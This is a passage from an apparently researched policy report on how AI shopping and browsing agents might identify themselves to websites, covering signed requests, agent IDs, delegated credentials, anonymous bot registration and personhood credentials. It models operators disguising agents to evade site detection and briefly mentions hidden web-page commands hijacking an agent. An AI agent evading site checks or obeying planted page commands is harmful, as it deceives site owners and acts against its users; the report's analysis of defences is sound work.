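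Payment might persuade some publishers to admit agents. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) reports that Cloudflare announced wallets for agents in August 2026, with identity as an option. If a few cents per page makes up for the lost advertising, a publisher may not care much who paid.

### A worked example

The following invented numbers show how an operator might choose between signing and disguise. Suppose a shopping agent would earn its operator $10,000 a month from a site if all its visits got through. If the site detects the agent in disguise, it blocks the agent for the month. The operator also loses $5,000 of business elsewhere, because Cloudflare withdraws its trusted status. If p is the chance of detection, disguise is worth on average

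(1 − p) × $10,000 − p × $5,000 = $10,000 − $15,000p

A product-review site blocks signed agents on every page with adverts. The remaining pages are worth $1,000 a month to the operator. A shop lets signed agents skip its CAPTCHAs but asks the customer to confirm each order. The confirmation step loses a few sales, so signing is worth $8,500 there.

| Chance of detection | Value of disguise | Better choice at the review site (signing worth $1,000) | Better choice at the shop (signing worth $8,500) |
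|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9,250 | Disguise | Disguise |
| 30% | $5,500 | Disguise | Sign |
| 70% | −$500 | Sign | Sign |

The operator starts signing at the shop once the chance of detection passes 10%, but at the review site only once it passes 60%. These thresholds depend on how much the operator would lose if it lost its trusted status. A famous company that would lose $50,000 would sign at the shop above 2.5% and at the review site above 15%. An unknown company with no trusted status to lose would sign only above 15% at the shop and 90% at the review site.

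A site that wants unknown operators to sign should probably start by treating signed agents better, because it has little to threaten those operators with. Raising p may also be difficult, because agents like Comet are hard to spot and a stricter detector will block more people by mistake.

### Making someone answer for the agent

Several proposals would give a site more than the operator's name. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggest giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. A shop or an investigator could use the ID to look up, for example, whether the instance has a safety certificate or whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan and colleagues think IDs make most sense for systems that can have large effects, such as those that make payments or contact people.

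If a company had accepted liability for its agent, a shop cheated by the agent could use the ID to find out which company to sue. The main drawback is the risk to privacy. If every session had its own ID and the company kept the records, a court or a hacker could find out what each user had asked an agent to do. Limiting IDs to purchases and similar actions would reduce this risk, since shops already keep records of their customers' orders.

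Delegation proposals focus on the user's permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the systems that people already use to sign in to one website with an account from another. A user could issue a credential that lets an agent spend up to $50 at a pet shop and do nothing else. If the user later disputed the order, the shop could prove that the user had authorised the agent. The limit would also reduce the damage if a hidden command on a web page hijacked the agent.

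Web Bot Auth doesn't prove delegation. Meunier and Major describe a request signed by both Alice's agent and the remote browser it uses. The signatures show that the browser forwarded the agent's request, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare announced a coalition in November 2026 to develop standards for delegation, but did not name the members. Rijo also describes a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent.

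This kind of ID is less intrusive than a name, but if an agent sent the same code to every site, the sites could combine their records and track one user across the web. A different code for each site would prevent this and still let a shop ban a customer who kept committing fraud.

A legislature could instead require agents to identify themselves to websites. The chatbot laws mostly protect people who talk to an AI and don't clearly create such a duty. New York's bill on stealth crawlers comes closer. In the worked example, adding a $50,000 fine would lower the threshold at the review site from 60% to about 14% if every operator caught in disguise paid it. Fraudsters who are hard to find would mostly escape the fine. The law would also need an exemption for journalists and researchers who investigate websites.

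### Refusing unsigned automation

A site could block every visitor that appears to be automated and has no signature. Nottingham (2025), in *webbotauth usecases*, describes a narrower rule for sites under heavy load. The site would admit well-behaved signed bots and block other visitors only if they make more requests than a web browser conceivably could. This rule wouldn't block a person reading a few pages, but it would also let through a disguised agent that makes requests slowly.

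As more honest agents sign, a site can block unsigned visits that look automated and turn away fewer welcome visitors, even though a signature can't expose a disguised bot. Suppose 1,000 visits look automated: 500 from agents the site wants, 400 from scrapers, and 100 from people with unusual software. Blocking them all would turn away 600 welcome visitors. If 450 of the wanted agents signed, the site could block only the unsigned visits and turn away 150 welcome visitors.

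The strongest objection is that a few large networks would decide which bots may use the web. The protocol is fairly open, since an operator can publish a key without permission, but getting sites to trust that key is harder. Agent Community complains that Cloudflare's programme is centralised, requires a minimum amount of traffic and removes inactive bots. Some quality control is reasonable, but a small archive that crawls a few sites once a year might never qualify.

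Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, are more concerned about what individual sites would do with the names. A site could single out a bot even if the bot was acting in the public interest. They propose that bots instead register with an organisation they call an anchor, which might check that the operator is a real company or charge it $100. The bot then uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, to show a site that it has registered. The site learns which anchor approved the bot, but not which bot it is.

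A site could still limit how many requests each bot makes. But it couldn't use the system to ban one bot or review its past activity, so it would have to rely on the anchor to remove bad bots. An operator might also get around the request limit by registering many times. If each $100 registration allowed 1,000 requests a day, a scraper that wanted 100,000 pages a day would need 100 registrations, costing $10,000. That would deter a hobbyist more than a well-funded AI company. Rescorla and Barnes describe their design as an early draft that has not yet had much security analysis.

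### Proving that a visitor is human

Sites could also ask people to prove they are human, instead of asking agents to identify themselves. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted issuer, such as a government, give each person one credential, which they could use to prove to websites that they are human without revealing who they are. The limit of one per person would make it hard for someone running a million fake accounts to get a million credentials.

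In June 2026, Cloudflare announced a related project called PACT with the teams behind Chrome, Firefox and Edge. TechSpot (2026) compares it to a reusable, privacy-protecting CAPTCHA result, although PACT is meant to show whether a site should welcome the traffic, not just whether the visitor is human. According to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, the design prevents sites from using the token to track people or reconstruct their browsing history.

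Good cryptography may solve the tracking problem without preventing sites from asking visitors to prove more. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* quotes a warning that once sites can verify anonymous proofs, "what gets proven can expand". A site might first ask for proof that a visitor is human and later require a Google account. People who couldn't or wouldn't get the required credential would lose access to pages that anyone can read today.

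A personhood credential also can't show whether a person or software is clicking. A Comet user could keep the credential in the same browser as the Assistant, and a site would then receive valid proof of a human while software did the shopping. The credential would help against spam by limiting how many accounts that person could open, but Amazon couldn't use it to decide whether to ask the customer to confirm an order.
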